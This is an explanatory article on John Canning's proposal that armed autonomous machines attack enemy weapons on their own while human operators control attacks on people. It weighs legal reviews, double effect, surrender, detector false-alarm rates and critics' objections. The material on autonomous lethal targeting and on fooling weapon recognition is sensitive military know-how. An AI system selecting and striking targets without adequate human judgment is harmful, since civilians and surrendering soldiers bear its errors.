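# John Canning's Proposal to "Let the Machines Target Other Machines"

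## What did John Canning propose, and why?

John S. Canning was an engineer at the Dahlgren Division of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, a weapons laboratory in Virginia. In September 2006 he publicly proposed that armed robots should be free to choose and attack enemy weapons and other military equipment on their own, but that human operators should control any attack aimed at people. He continued to defend the idea until at least 2014.

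The rule concerns armed autonomous systems, which are weapon-carrying machines that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Most armed drones of the early 2000s were not autonomous in this sense, because a remote crew decided when to fire. Requiring a human to approve or carry out each use of a weapon is known as keeping an operator in the loop. Canning wanted to drop that requirement for attacks on materiel (military equipment such as rifles, vehicles, missiles and radars) but keep it for attacks on people. He framed the proposal in terms of the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules that limit how wars may be fought.

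### From a meeting with lawyers to a set of slides

The Navy was already studying unmanned vehicles when Canning took up the question of arming them in late 2002. He described this background in a 2005 technical report, whose introduction is available in a web-forum post by Grey Havoc, *a definitive work on factors impacting the arming of unmanned vehicles*. A study at the Dahlgren Division's Coastal Systems Station, published in 2001, laid out a framework for using unmanned systems across the main naval missions. A panel of the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which worked from June 2002 to March 2003, called their combat potential virtually unlimited. Neither discussed weapons in detail. Canning thought that the American public's expectation of few American casualties favored sending machines to fight, but that policymakers feared autonomous machines would go "out of control" and kill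 the wrong people. That fear had eased somewhat, he thought, after the Predator drone successfully fired Hellfire missiles in Afghanistan and Yemen.

On 23 September 2003 the laboratory hosted a meeting of engineers and government lawyers. Canning recalled in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009) that the engineers wanted to know what it would take to produce machines "that could decide for themselves when to pull the trigger." They had concluded that the law was likely to be a major problem, so they invited lawyers from the International Law Division of the Navy's Office of the Judge Advocate General and from the general counsel's office of the Secretary of Defense.

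Canning later described the Navy lawyers' position in a 2010 chapter that he wrote with Gerhard Dabringer of the Austrian Military Chaplaincy. *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* says that the lawyers were going to require an operator in the loop for any armed unmanned system designed to target people. Autonomous use of weapons might be possible if engineers designed the system to target the "bow" or the "arrow" and not the human "archer". On this account, the rule began as a condition that emerged from talks with lawyers. Canning turned it into a general design principle and looked for weapons already in service that fitted it. The chapter doesn't date these talks. The 2003 meeting seems the most likely occasion, but they could have continued for years afterwards.

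Canning wrote a conference paper with Riggs, Holland and Blakelock in 2004, and the technical report came a year later. On 7 September 2006 he gave a talk in Washington at a conference run by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body. The agenda of NDIA's *3rd Annual Disruptive Technology Conference* (2006) lists him as chief engineer for "Advanced Engagement & Autonomous Warfare Systems" at Dahlgren. His paper on legal and policy issues came out in 2008. In 2009 the engineering magazine *IEEE Technology and Society* published his article recalling the 2003 meeting.

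The earliest available text that states the rule is the slides from Canning's 2006 talk, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, but the rule may well be older. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), three academics who wrote a report on military robots for the US Navy, cite the 2004 paper for the claim that it is too difficult to design a machine that can tell a combatant from a non-combatant. The rule follows from that premise, but the citation does not show whether Canning and his co-authors had already drawn that conclusion in 2004.

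The press picked up the slides in April 2007. In *Robot Rules of War*, Trimble (2007) called the idea Canning's "brainchild" and reported that legal representatives in the Office of the Secretary of Defense denied any knowledge of it or interest in it. Canning's laboratory had invited lawyers from that office in 2003, but they could have discussed the general problem then without ever seeing the 2006 slides. Canning was speaking for himself, and he attached a disclaimer to the 2010 chapter stating that its views were not the Navy's.

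### An operator for every machine

Canning set out to solve a practical problem of manpower. Under what he called "today's paradigm of warfare", someone had to stay in the weapons-release loop of every armed unmanned system to keep it from killing anyone by accident, which in effect "welded" an operator to each machine. Trimble went too far in presenting this as an absolute requirement of the law of armed conflict, since Canning himself pointed to American air-defense systems and naval mines that already engaged targets automatically.

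Giving each machine its own operator becomes costly when there are many machines because, as Canning and Dabringer noted, personnel are typically the largest expense over a system's life. They wanted to move from "one operator, one machine" to "one operator, many machines". The number of machines was growing quickly. By their count, the US armed forces had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010.

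As an illustration with invented figures, suppose one person can oversee 20 machines, provided the machines attack materiel on their own.

| Size of force | One operator per machine | One operator per 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 10 operators | 1 operator |
| 1,000 machines | 1,000 operators | 50 operators |

The second arrangement requires 9 fewer people for the small force and 950 fewer for the large one. If the large force has to fight around the clock in three shifts, it needs 3,000 operators under the first arrangement and 150 under the second.

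The size of this saving would depend on how often the machines encounter human targets. Canning's rule requires an operator to take control whenever the target is a person, and one operator can presumably direct only one such attack at a time. If 100 of the 1,000 machines needed an operator at the same moment, the 50 operators could handle only half of them. The arrangement would therefore work much better against tanks and radars than against scattered riflemen. Operators are also only part of the staff the military must pay. Canning and Dabringer acknowledged that drones' ability to watch an area continuously had created more work, and that the military needed more people to maintain and operate them.

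Canning also objected to the welded operator on performance grounds, calling it a "performance- and cost-killer", though he wrote less about performance than cost. He wanted stabilized weapons that shoot faster and straighter than a person can. He also wanted them to stay "inside the enemy's OODA loop", meaning that they would observe, orient, decide and act before the opponent had finished doing the same. This is harder when a distant human must look at a picture and press a button.

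### The legal weapons review

The Navy could benefit from cheaper and faster machines only if it could lawfully buy them. Before the military acquires a weapon, US policy requires a legal weapons review to check that it can be used lawfully. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places a similar duty on its parties. The United States is not a party, but its practice of reviewing weapons predates the treaty, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

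Canning set out the three questions that reviewers ask:

1. Does the weapon cause suffering that is needless, or out of proportion to the military advantage that its users can reasonably expect? Severe suffering alone does not make a weapon unlawful.
2. Can its users control it so that it strikes a lawful target? In other words, can it discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets?
3. Does any treaty or domestic law specifically prohibit acquiring or using it?

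Reviewers answer these questions only for the military's intended use of the weapon, since a soldier can use any lawful weapon unlawfully. Misuse in the field falls under the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. This helps to explain why Canning framed his rule as a principle of design. If engineers build a machine to aim at rifles and missile launchers, attacking those weapons is the intended use that reviewers have to judge.

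Canning considered the second question the critical one for armed autonomous systems. He did not explain why the other two mattered less, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. An ordinary machine gun wounds people in the same way whether a soldier or a robot fires it, and no treaty bans it, so the first and third questions have much the same answers in both cases. The answer to the second can differ because, without an operator in the loop to tell soldiers from civilians, the machine has to do it.

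Canning doubted that a machine could tell enemies from civilians. One of his slides contrasted a cruise ship with a warship, and people "who are just mad at you" with a determined enemy. Canning and Dabringer developed the point with the example of insurgents, who dress like the civilians around them. Human troops find it hard to tell the two apart, and Canning and Dabringer saw no reason to think it would be easier for a machine. From conversations with lawyers for the Navy and the Secretary of Defense, they reported that a machine that targeted humans on its own was unlikely to pass a weapons review. This is Canning's account of the lawyers' views, and it predicts the outcome of a review that had not taken place. It does explain his proposal, in which the designer tries to avoid the problem by building a machine that never has to tell one person from another.

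### The rule and the two target tables

Canning's rule has two parts. The first is "Let the machines target other machines". He proposed that engineers design armed unmanned systems to automatically identify, target, and neutralize or destroy an enemy's weapons, but not the people using them. The machines might also carry non-lethal devices to persuade those people to drop their weapons first. The second part is "Let men target men". If commanders decide they must attack a person, for example to disable the enemy's command structure, a human operator takes remote control of the machine.

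The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) described this second half as a duty to seek an operator's permission. Canning's own wording suggests a larger human role. He wrote of systems "remotely controllable" by operators inside the weapons-control loop, which sounds more like operating the weapon than answering its requests. The Register also wondered how an air-defense radar could tell a piloted jet from a missile quickly enough to determine when permission was needed. This difficulty would not have come up for Canning, because his rule depends on what the machine aims at, not on who might die, and a jet is a weapon whether or not someone is in it.

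Canning linked the two halves of his proposal with a control he called "Dial-a-Level" autonomy. He described it as a way to switch between two modes, one in which the machine attacks materiel by itself and one in which an operator fires, although the name suggests a scale with many settings. He did not specify who makes the switch, or when, which matters for the manpower argument. If a person has to watch each machine to notice that its next target is human, much of the manpower saving disappears. If the machine makes the switch itself, it must first recognize that the situation calls for an attack on a person, which is close to the judgment that Canning did not trust it to make.

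Two tables in the slides show how the rule narrows the choice of targets. Each table sorts locations by whether the people there are a valid military objective and whether the things there are. In law, a military objective is an object that an attacker may strike because it contributes to military action and striking it gives a definite military advantage. Canning also used the phrase for people whom an attacker may lawfully target.

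The first table gives the legal position for any attacker. Next to it, Canning quoted Major R. Craig Burton, a military lawyer, as saying that there is often little legal difference between a gunman and his gun.

| | People are a valid objective | People are not a valid objective |
|---|---|---|
| Things are a valid objective | Target all | Target things |
| Things are not a valid objective | Target people | Can't target |

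The second table applies when the machine acts alone. The cells that change are in bold.

| | People are a valid objective | People are not a valid objective |
|---|---|---|
| Things are a valid objective | **Target things, but not people** | Target things |
| Things are not a valid objective | **Won't target** | Can't target |

Both changes fall in the column where the law would let an attacker aim at people. If an enemy officer is walking unarmed past a row of shops, a soldier may shoot him but the machine may not, so an operator has to take over if commanders want him dead. If the officer is beside a missile launcher, the machine may attack the launcher on its own, but it may not aim at him. The other column stays the same. A missile launcher with only civilians nearby can still be a target for the machine, subject to the ordinary legal limits on harming those civilians.

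Canning distinguished between the two verbs, using "can't target" for what the law forbids to everyone and "won't target" for a restraint that the designers adopt voluntarily. He wrote that "we are purposefully restricting the target set." His rule is therefore stricter than the law he was trying to satisfy. He gave up some lawful targets in the hope of getting permission to attack the rest without an operator.

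### Saving lives and saving money

One of his two reasons for thinking the trade worth making was humanitarian. The slides open with the dead of past wars and the bombed cities of the Second World War, and Canning argued there that destruction beyond military need can prolong a war and make a lasting peace harder to achieve. Machines that targeted weapons might disarm an enemy force without killing its soldiers. A soldier could save his life by abandoning his weapon, but would die if he kept using it. By 2010 Canning and Dabringer were calling the shift from killing to disarming a fundamental improvement in the ethics of war.

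Canning's other reason was cost. In the summary of the same slides, he wrote that the widespread use of armed, fully autonomous systems would be impossible without his concept, "from cost and performance standpoints".

The cost argument seems to have come first. The engineers called the 2003 meeting to find out how to build machines that could fire on their own, and the restriction to materiel came out of talks about what lawyers would accept. That is no reason to doubt that Canning meant the humanitarian argument, which takes up a good part of the 2006 slides. But the two arguments do not always support the same design. A navy trying to save money would want many cheap robots with ordinary guns, while sparing the man with the rifle requires a more elaborate machine that can warn him, give him time to respond, and use non-lethal devices to separate him from his weapon.

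## Does destroying a weapon spare the person using it?

Canning's 2006 slides describe a machine that would go to some trouble to keep the enemy alive. Canning set it out as lists of equipment and abilities spread over several slides, but together they give a fairly clear order for an attack:

1. The machine searches the battlefield for weapons, probably with a mixture of imaging radar, infrared and low-light cameras, since Canning expected no single sensor to be enough.
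2. It identifies an object as a weapon and passes information about unfamiliar weapons to other machines.
3. It warns the holder that it is about to attack the weapon, so that he can abandon it. Canning suggested a Long-Range Acoustic Device, which is a very powerful loudspeaker.
4. It uses a non-lethal device to separate the holder from the weapon. Canning's example was Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully.
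5. It destroys the weapon with a gun, a missile or a directed-energy weapon such as a laser.
6. It keeps a record of its sensor data from before and during the attack.

Canning compared the recorder to the video cameras in police cars. He feared that an enemy would trick a machine into killing the wrong people and that political support would then vanish, so he wanted a recording that could supply "direct evidence of enemy guilt". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Building a Better WarBot* (2008) that similar records should help establish who was responsible when a machine's operation went wrong, including its operators and designers. The same recordings could serve both purposes, provided that the military kept those that embarrassed it.

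The fifth step need not involve a gun. Canning and Dabringer describe Canning's "dream machine", which marches up to an enemy soldier, takes his rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, hands back the pieces and tells him to have a nice day. Canning still had a saw in mind in 2014, but he added that the machine must look able to kill. Presumably a soldier has little reason to give up his rifle to a machine he thinks is harmless.

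Canning did not give a figure for how long the machine should wait after its warning. The omission is awkward because he also wanted machines to act faster than the enemy could respond, and a warning is useless unless the enemy has time to respond.

### An incoming missile

Canning supported his legal argument by pointing to five weapons that could already attack without an operator approving each shot. The dates come from his slides, so "present" means 2006.

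| Weapon | Dates | What it attacks | Are there people in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | 1980–present | Anti-ship missiles and aircraft at short range | Not in a missile, but usually in an aircraft |
| Aegis ships in "Auto-Special" mode | 1973–present | Threats from the air | As above |
| Patriot missile system | 1984–present | Threats from the air | As above |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | 1983–about 1992 | Ships | Yes |
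| CAPTOR mine | 1979–2000 | Submerged submarines | Yes |

An incoming missile is the easiest case for Canning's rule. It has nobody aboard, so there is no one to warn or separate from it, and shooting it down saves the people it would have hit. Canning's slide on Patriot describes a missile that travels about a mile every second and is perhaps 50 miles away when the radar locks on, which leaves less than a minute to stop it.

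The shortage of time may justify defenses such as Phalanx more than the fact that their targets are things. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) suggests that the military can excuse Phalanx from the usual demand for human "eyes on target" because it is a last line of defense against imminent threats. If that is the reason, Phalanx is a poor precedent for a machine that searches for parked tanks. The paper also offers a broader argument, that a well-tested target-recognition program could replace human eyes. That argument would cover parked tanks, but it depends on how well the program works.

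### A crewed tank or ship

Tomahawk and CAPTOR are closer to what Canning was proposing, since Tomahawk searched for a target and CAPTOR waited for one. Sailors fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in the general direction of an enemy vessel, and it flew a winding search pattern until its radar locked on to a ship. CAPTOR listened underwater for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a homing torpedo when it detected a target.

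Both weapons attacked crewed vessels, and a torpedo that sinks a submerged submarine will probably kill everyone inside. Canning accepted that people may still die in such attacks, but "as a secondary consequence" of attacking the weapon. The two precedents support his legal argument, because the US Navy had already fielded weapons that selected crewed targets by themselves, but they count against the humanitarian argument, because the weapons did nothing to spare the crews.

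Canning and Dabringer answered that a machine can stop a vehicle without destroying it. They distinguished between weapons that the enemy carries, such as a rifle, and weapons that he rides in, such as a tank or warship. For the second kind, they proposed a "mobility kill", such as disabling a ship's engine or steering, or a "mission kill", such as putting a hole through the barrel of a tank's main gun, which would make the tank useless but might leave its crew unhurt.

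Targeting weapons would be an improvement on sinking ships, but the crew would still be in danger. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, replied to Canning that even a low-energy strike on a tank's cannon, an artillery piece or an aircraft's missile rails could kill the crew, and that an attack on a ship's guns could put a hole in the ship. How many would survive depends on the weapon and the range, and neither Canning nor Sparrow gave figures.

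As a fallback, Canning and Dabringer argued that any crew members who died were legitimate targets anyway, so a limited amount of "human collateral damage" may be acceptable. They are right that the crew are legitimate targets, but "collateral damage" is the wrong term because it means harm to civilians or their property, not to sailors on an enemy warship.

### The comparison with landmines

Canning also supported his proposal by comparing two kinds of landmine. Most countries have given up anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, while anti-tank mines have attracted much less opposition. He took this to show the importance of targeting the bow or the arrow rather than the archer.

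On his own slide, Canning gives a different explanation. The essential problem with anti-personnel mines, he says, is that they stay lethal for decades and endanger civilians long after a war. Four years later, he and Dabringer blamed the mines' inability to tell a soldier from a child. Lin and colleagues blamed the absence of anyone watching the target. All three explanations could be partly true, but only the second has much to do with whether the weapon targets people or things. The third would count against any machine that attacks with no one watching the target, whatever the target is.

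The law on naval mines is a better test, because these mines target ships rather than people. Sparrow notes that a 1907 Hague Convention prohibits free-floating contact mines that do not become harmless within an hour. So a weapon can satisfy Canning's rule and still be unlawful because its users cannot control what it hits.

### A soldier holding a rifle

A rifle is the hardest case because it is in someone's hands. A man who lets go of his rifle should survive the saw. But Canning's slides also list guns and missiles among the tools for destroying weapons, and a missile that hits a rifle will kill the man holding it. In 2015, Sparrow doubted that a machine able to disarm soldiers without harming them was likely or practical. He also preferred to call non-lethal weapons "sub-lethal", because a microwave beam can burn people or give them heart attacks if they can't get out of its way.

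The main objection to Canning's rule starts from Major Burton's remark, on Canning's own slides, that in many situations "legally there's no difference" between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. The Register concluded in 2007 that a robot could decide on its own to destroy an AK-47 and kill the man carrying it, who would be counted as collateral damage. The robot would not need an operator's approval, because the gun would officially be the target.

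The Register made the same legal mistake as Canning and Dabringer. Burton used the phrase "collateral damage" for people and property that are not military objectives, but an enemy soldier with a rifle is a military objective. Correcting the mistake makes the objection stronger, because the law lets the robot's owners kill the soldier deliberately, so they would not need an excuse for his death. His protection is Canning's voluntary limit on what the machine may aim at, and that limit does not control what else the shot hits.

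A machine that targets rifles still has to judge the people carrying them. Sparrow's 2008 paper gives the example of a tribesman who carries an AK-47 because that is the local custom. Even if the machine recognizes the rifle, whether the rifle is a military objective depends on who is carrying it and what he means to do with it, which is the question Canning hoped to avoid.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

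Canning's phrase "secondary consequence" resembles an old idea in moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. It holds that a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
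- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Destroying the missile passes easily, since normally nobody dies. Destroying the tank passes if the attacker wants only to stop it and has a good enough reason, because a disabled tank is just as useful to him if the crew climb out alive.

If the machine breaks the rifle and its owner walks away unhurt, a commander who wanted to disarm the owner would be satisfied, but one who wanted him dead, and targeted the rifle to avoid having to find an operator, would be disappointed. The doctrine can excuse the first commander and condemn the second, but nobody can tell them apart from the machine's aim, because it does the same thing for both.

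Even the first commander's case is shaky if he uses a missile. When one blast is certain to destroy both the rifle and the man holding it, it sounds strained to say that the commander intended only to break the rifle. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. A stricter version of the doctrine also requires an attacker to reduce the harm he foresees, even at some disadvantage to himself. Canning's warnings and non-lethal devices would do much to meet that requirement, so they matter more to the moral case for his rule than the choice of target does.

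The law has its own test, proportionality, for harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The test does not count harm to enemy soldiers, because they are lawful targets while they can fight and weakening the enemy's forces is part of the advantage the attacker seeks.

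Suppose a machine finds a mortar with a crew of three and two civilians nearby. The legal rule of proportionality compares the harm to the two civilians with the value of silencing the mortar. If the civilians leave, there is no civilian harm to weigh, and the rule does not require the machine to use a saw instead of a bomb. Other rules still protect the crew from needlessly cruel weapons, and from attack once they are out of the fight. Some moral accounts of proportionality are more generous to the crew than the law is. Sparrow describes proportionality in the ethics of war as concerned especially, but not exclusively, with civilian casualties.

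The risk to civilians is also a problem for Canning's proposal. In 2008, Sparrow gave the example of a mortar firing from a hospital car park. The mortar is clearly a weapon, but attacking it might kill far too many bystanders, and someone has to judge that risk before the machine fires. Sparrow thought that machines would be unable to do so reliably for the foreseeable future "barring some remarkable breakthrough" in AI, and concluded that a human had to stay in the loop. AI has advanced enormously since then, so his forecast is weak evidence about what machines can judge now. If his conclusion still holds, though, Canning's proposal would reduce the need for operators much less than he hoped, even when every target is a weapon.

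### The choice to drop the weapon and live

Canning responds to the worry about the rifleman by saying the man can save himself if he abandons his weapon. This offer is more than the law requires, since attackers generally don't have to give the enemy a chance to surrender before they strike. Lin and colleagues described the same offer more cautiously, writing that a fighter who keeps his weapon greatly raises his risk of being "unintentionally harmed" while the robot disables it.

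The bargain is fair only to people who can act on the warning. A soldier deafened by gunfire will not hear the loudspeaker, and another may not understand the language. A wounded man may be lying on his rifle. Tank crews need time to climb out, and a submarine crew cannot leave a submerged boat. Canning's slides do not cover these cases. A longer wait or a warning in several languages would help with some of them, but a longer wait would also give a determined enemy more time to shoot.

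People who are surrendering have a stronger claim. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Sparrow argued in a 2015 article that surrender may be much harder for machines to recognize than a tank, because the signals vary and the machine has to interpret what people intend. He granted that attacking only weapons would reduce but not eliminate the risk of killing soldiers who have surrendered, so the duty to recognize surrender would remain.

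How much Canning's rule helps depends on how people surrender. It probably works best for a rifleman, who typically drops his weapon, leaves cover and raises his hands. Once he is far enough from the rifle, a machine can destroy it without harming him, even if the machine has not detected his surrender. Destroying the rifle also makes it harder for him to rejoin the fight, which is useful when nobody is nearby to take him prisoner.

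Tank crews are much worse off. According to Sparrow, they usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on top of the tank or beside it. The tank is still a weapon, so a machine that looks only for weapons could attack it and kill the crew, who no longer have any armor around them. Sparrow thought that machines might be able to learn these signals, along with the flags and lights that ships use. Submarines surrender by surfacing or by underwater telephone. CAPTOR ignored anything on the surface, so it was unlikely to hit a submarine that had surrendered.

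The time between launch and attack also matters. Sparrow compared weapons to dogs on a leash. A weapon on a "tight leash" strikes soon after launch at targets that a person has just observed and can check for surrender. A weapon on a "long leash" may roam for days and choose among targets that nobody has looked at. Phalanx is on a tight leash and CAPTOR was on a long one. Canning's plan for a few operators to oversee many machines also seems to need a long leash. Sparrow worried that using such weapons might breach the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, but said he remained "conflicted".

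Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction when they call autonomous weapons unlawful because the weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. As Wood quotes it, the principle requires combatants not to make civilians the object of attack and not to attack indiscriminately. These are duties of the people who use a weapon, and they could perhaps fulfill them by choosing carefully where and when to release it. This would be a good defense of CAPTOR in waters where only enemy submarines operate, but a weaker defense of a robot patrolling a town, where someone may surrender at any moment.

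### "Kill the source"

One of Canning's slides, on how the machines should protect themselves, fits badly with the rest. On it, he first tells designers to expect enemy fire. Among the "active defenses", he recommends taking out the source of that fire because "hostile intent is already established", and the next line is "Kill the source".

If the source is the man with the rifle, this contradicts the rule that machines should not target people. Canning may have meant the rifle itself. Elsewhere in the slides he wrote of using lethal weapons "to kill their weapons", so for him "kill" did not always imply a human victim. But a rifle has no hostile intent, so that phrase makes sense only as a reason for using force against a person. Even if he meant the rifle, a machine that fires back at a muzzle flash skips the warning and will often hit the man holding the weapon.

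This could happen often, because a soldier who sees an armed machine coming to take his rifle has an obvious reason to shoot at it. If the machine then returns fire automatically, Canning's sequence ends at the first step for the people it was meant to disarm. In Canning's favor, someone who is shooting has plainly not surrendered, so the machine would be firing at a lawful target.

In a 2008 paper, Sparrow questions whether the machine should defend itself in this way at all. A soldier under fire may shoot back to save his life, but nobody's life is at stake when the enemy shoots at an unmanned machine, so self-defense does not justify killing to protect it. Friendly troops nearby would change that, and the price of the machine might too, at least for the military that has to replace it. Lin and colleagues report the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that robots can hold their fire because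 they have no instinct for self-preservation, but they ask how practical this is with machines that may cost millions of dollars.

Canning's slide does list ways to protect the machine that would not break his rule: armor, spare components, and a system that shoots down rocket-propelled grenades in flight without attacking the person who fired them.

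## Can a machine reliably tell what is a weapon?

Canning's rule can spare civilians only if the machine recognizes weapons correctly. Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey of California Polytechnic State University took up this problem in a December 2008 report funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Lin and Abney worked on ethics, and Bekey was a roboticist. Lin directed the university's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which described the work as preliminary in its 2009 press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released*. In the report, the three thank both Canning and Noel Sharkey, one of his sharpest critics, for helpful discussions.

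The report runs to more than 100 pages, but Canning's rule gets only a paragraph in section 7.3 (page 77) and a mention in the eighth conclusion (page 91). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to tell combatants from non-combatants, and also to recognize fighters who are wounded or have surrendered.
2. Some experts think it is too difficult to build a machine that can do this, particularly when insurgents pose as civilians.
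3. One "workaround" is to let robots target only weapons, including hostile robots.
4. Other experts reply that a robot may be unable to target a weapon without targeting the person, or even to tell a weapon from a child's ice cream cone.
5. If these experts are right, the rule "merely postpones the discrimination problem". It still adds a layer of protection, so it merits further study.

Canning's rule replaces a question about a person (who is he, and what does he intend?) with a question about an object, which a camera can at least see. Saying that the rule "postpones" the problem therefore seems a little harsh. Sharkey's own work supports Canning on this point. *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) argued that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because the 1977 protocol defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, and that picking out insurgents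 requires understanding other people's intentions. A machine needs neither that definition nor that understanding to recognize a tank.

Canning wanted the machine to identify weapons instead of combatants, because he doubted that a machine could identify combatants at all. Identifying the weapon would be an "extra layer" only if the machine also had to confirm that the person holding it was a combatant.

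Even so, targeting weapons instead of combatants would protect many people. Lin and colleagues imagine a girl who chases a ball toward a robot in a building known to harbor terrorists. A machine looking for combatants might mistake her for an attacker, but one looking for weapons should not fire unless it mistakes the ball for a grenade.

### Sharkey's ice cream example

The example of the child with the ice cream comes from Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Lin and colleagues cite his November 2007 article in *Computer*. He used the example again in the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, writing that a robot could attack a child "because she points her ice cream at a robot to share". In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) answered Canning by name and called the scene a "mental image".

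This is a thought experiment, and Sharkey reported no test in which a machine made this mistake. In 2008 he also made the related claim, without qualification, that a robot cannot pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing its user. By 2012 he said only that this was true "in most circumstances".

Sharkey gave a better example, the BLU-108, a real American weapon that parachutes toward the ground and releases four small warheads. Each warhead has an infrared sensor that detects hot objects, such as vehicles, and a laser that measures their profile. Sharkey pointed out that these warheads would destroy buses, cars and trucks over a civilian area. The weapon attacks things and not people, as Canning wanted. But it can't tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, so a person has to do that by choosing where to drop it.

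### Why an accurate detector can still be mostly wrong

Even a very good detector will raise many false alarms where weapons are rare. In an invented example, a robot patrols a town and examines 100,000 objects that people are carrying, 100 of which are weapons. Its detector flags 99% of the weapons and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, so it flags 99 weapons and 999 objects that are not weapons.

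| | Flagged as a weapon | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other objects | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are weapons, *s* is the share of weapons that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake, then:

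Share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. In a trench where half the objects are weapons, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For even 90% of its alarms to be correct in the town, it could mistake no more than about one in 9,000 harmless objects for a weapon, instead of one in 100.

A second sensor could help a great deal. Suppose the robot treats an object as a weapon only when two detectors agree, each with the error rates above. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about 91% of alarms are real. This is a good argument for Canning's plan to combine imaging radar with infrared and low-light cameras. But the mistakes may well be related, since a realistic toy gun could fool two cameras as easily as one, and a metal one might fool the radar too.

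Canning's plan for machines to share information about new weapons would spread wrong identifications as quickly as correct ones.

### Other ways around the problem

Lin and colleagues list three other workarounds. One is to use combat robots only in a "kill box", a zone of heavy fighting where commanders can reasonably presume civilians have fled. Another is to give robots no means of defending themselves, so that they hold their fire more often. The third is to arm them only with non-lethal or less-than-lethal weapons, at least until they prove reliable.

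| Restriction | What the robot must still recognize | Who suffers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only weapons | Whether an object is a weapon | Someone holding or near a harmless object |
| Fight only in a kill box | Friendly troops, and enemies who have surrendered | Civilians who stayed behind, among others |
| No self-defense | Whatever its other orders require | Often only the robot's owner, who may lose it |
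| Non-lethal weapons only | Whatever its other orders require | Someone who will probably survive |

The kill box addresses false alarms most directly, because it raises the share of objects that really are weapons. It works only if the civilians have left. The old, the sick and people with nowhere to go often stay behind, and a robot programmed to treat everyone as an enemy cannot detect its mistake. Lin and colleagues credit the idea to Sharkey, but he doesn't seem to have been recommending it. He mentioned kill boxes in 2009 while warning that a determined government could build legal arguments for almost any use of these robots.

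Having robots give up self-defense would prevent some hasty shootings, but Lin and colleagues worried that an enemy could then trap a robot, recover it intact and reprogram it. Non-lethal weapons make mistakes less deadly but not less common, and they are of little use against a tank.

These restrictions can be combined. A robot that attacks only weapons, and only inside a kill box, would avoid most of the false alarms in the town example, and its mistakes would be less likely to hit a civilian, but it could not patrol the town.

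### As good as a human soldier

Lin and colleagues argued that it would be acceptable to deploy autonomous robots once extensive tests showed that their mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. Soldiers misidentify people too, and it would be odd to reject a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the soldier it replaces.

Much of Lin, Bekey and Abney's case in *Robots in War* (2009) concerns emotion. They cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary. A robot would not do this out of anger, but it could still mistake an ice cream for a gun. The survey measured misconduct, not mistaken identity, so it is little evidence that a robot would recognize weapons better than a soldier does.

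Canning wanted machines to take over decisions from remote operators, who are in no physical danger. The machine should therefore be compared with an operator looking at the same pictures, not with a frightened soldier, and should have to do at least as well.

Human operators do not set an especially high standard for identifying targets. Sharkey recounts the journalist Seymour Hersh's report that CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. They fired a missile that killed three people, later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal.

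Soldiers and robots with the same average error rate can also make mistakes in different ways. When a tired soldier makes an error, other soldiers usually don't repeat it, but every robot running the same software has the same flaw. If 1,000 robots mistake the same farm tool for a rifle, they could kill many farmers before anyone corrects the program. Once engineers find the flaw, though, they can correct it in every robot, which nobody can do with soldiers.

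The number of mistakes also depends on the number of robots. Canning wanted large numbers of machines, and a force that examines ten times as many objects at the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes.

Lin and colleagues recognized some of these difficulties, noting that a robot may run on millions of lines of code and that tests cannot reproduce everything that happens on a battlefield. They wanted robots to be tested in stages, with civilians involved only at the end. The human-soldier standard seems sensible as a minimum, but passing it in tests would be weak grounds for deploying thousands of robots in a city.

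### Deception by the enemy

An enemy could also cause these mistakes on purpose by making a harmless object look like a weapon, disguising a weapon as something harmless, or putting a real weapon among civilians. Sharkey suggested that an enemy might place weapons on the roof of a school or hospital. He also mentioned children whom fighters force to carry empty rifles. In both cases the machine could identify the weapon correctly and still harm innocent people.

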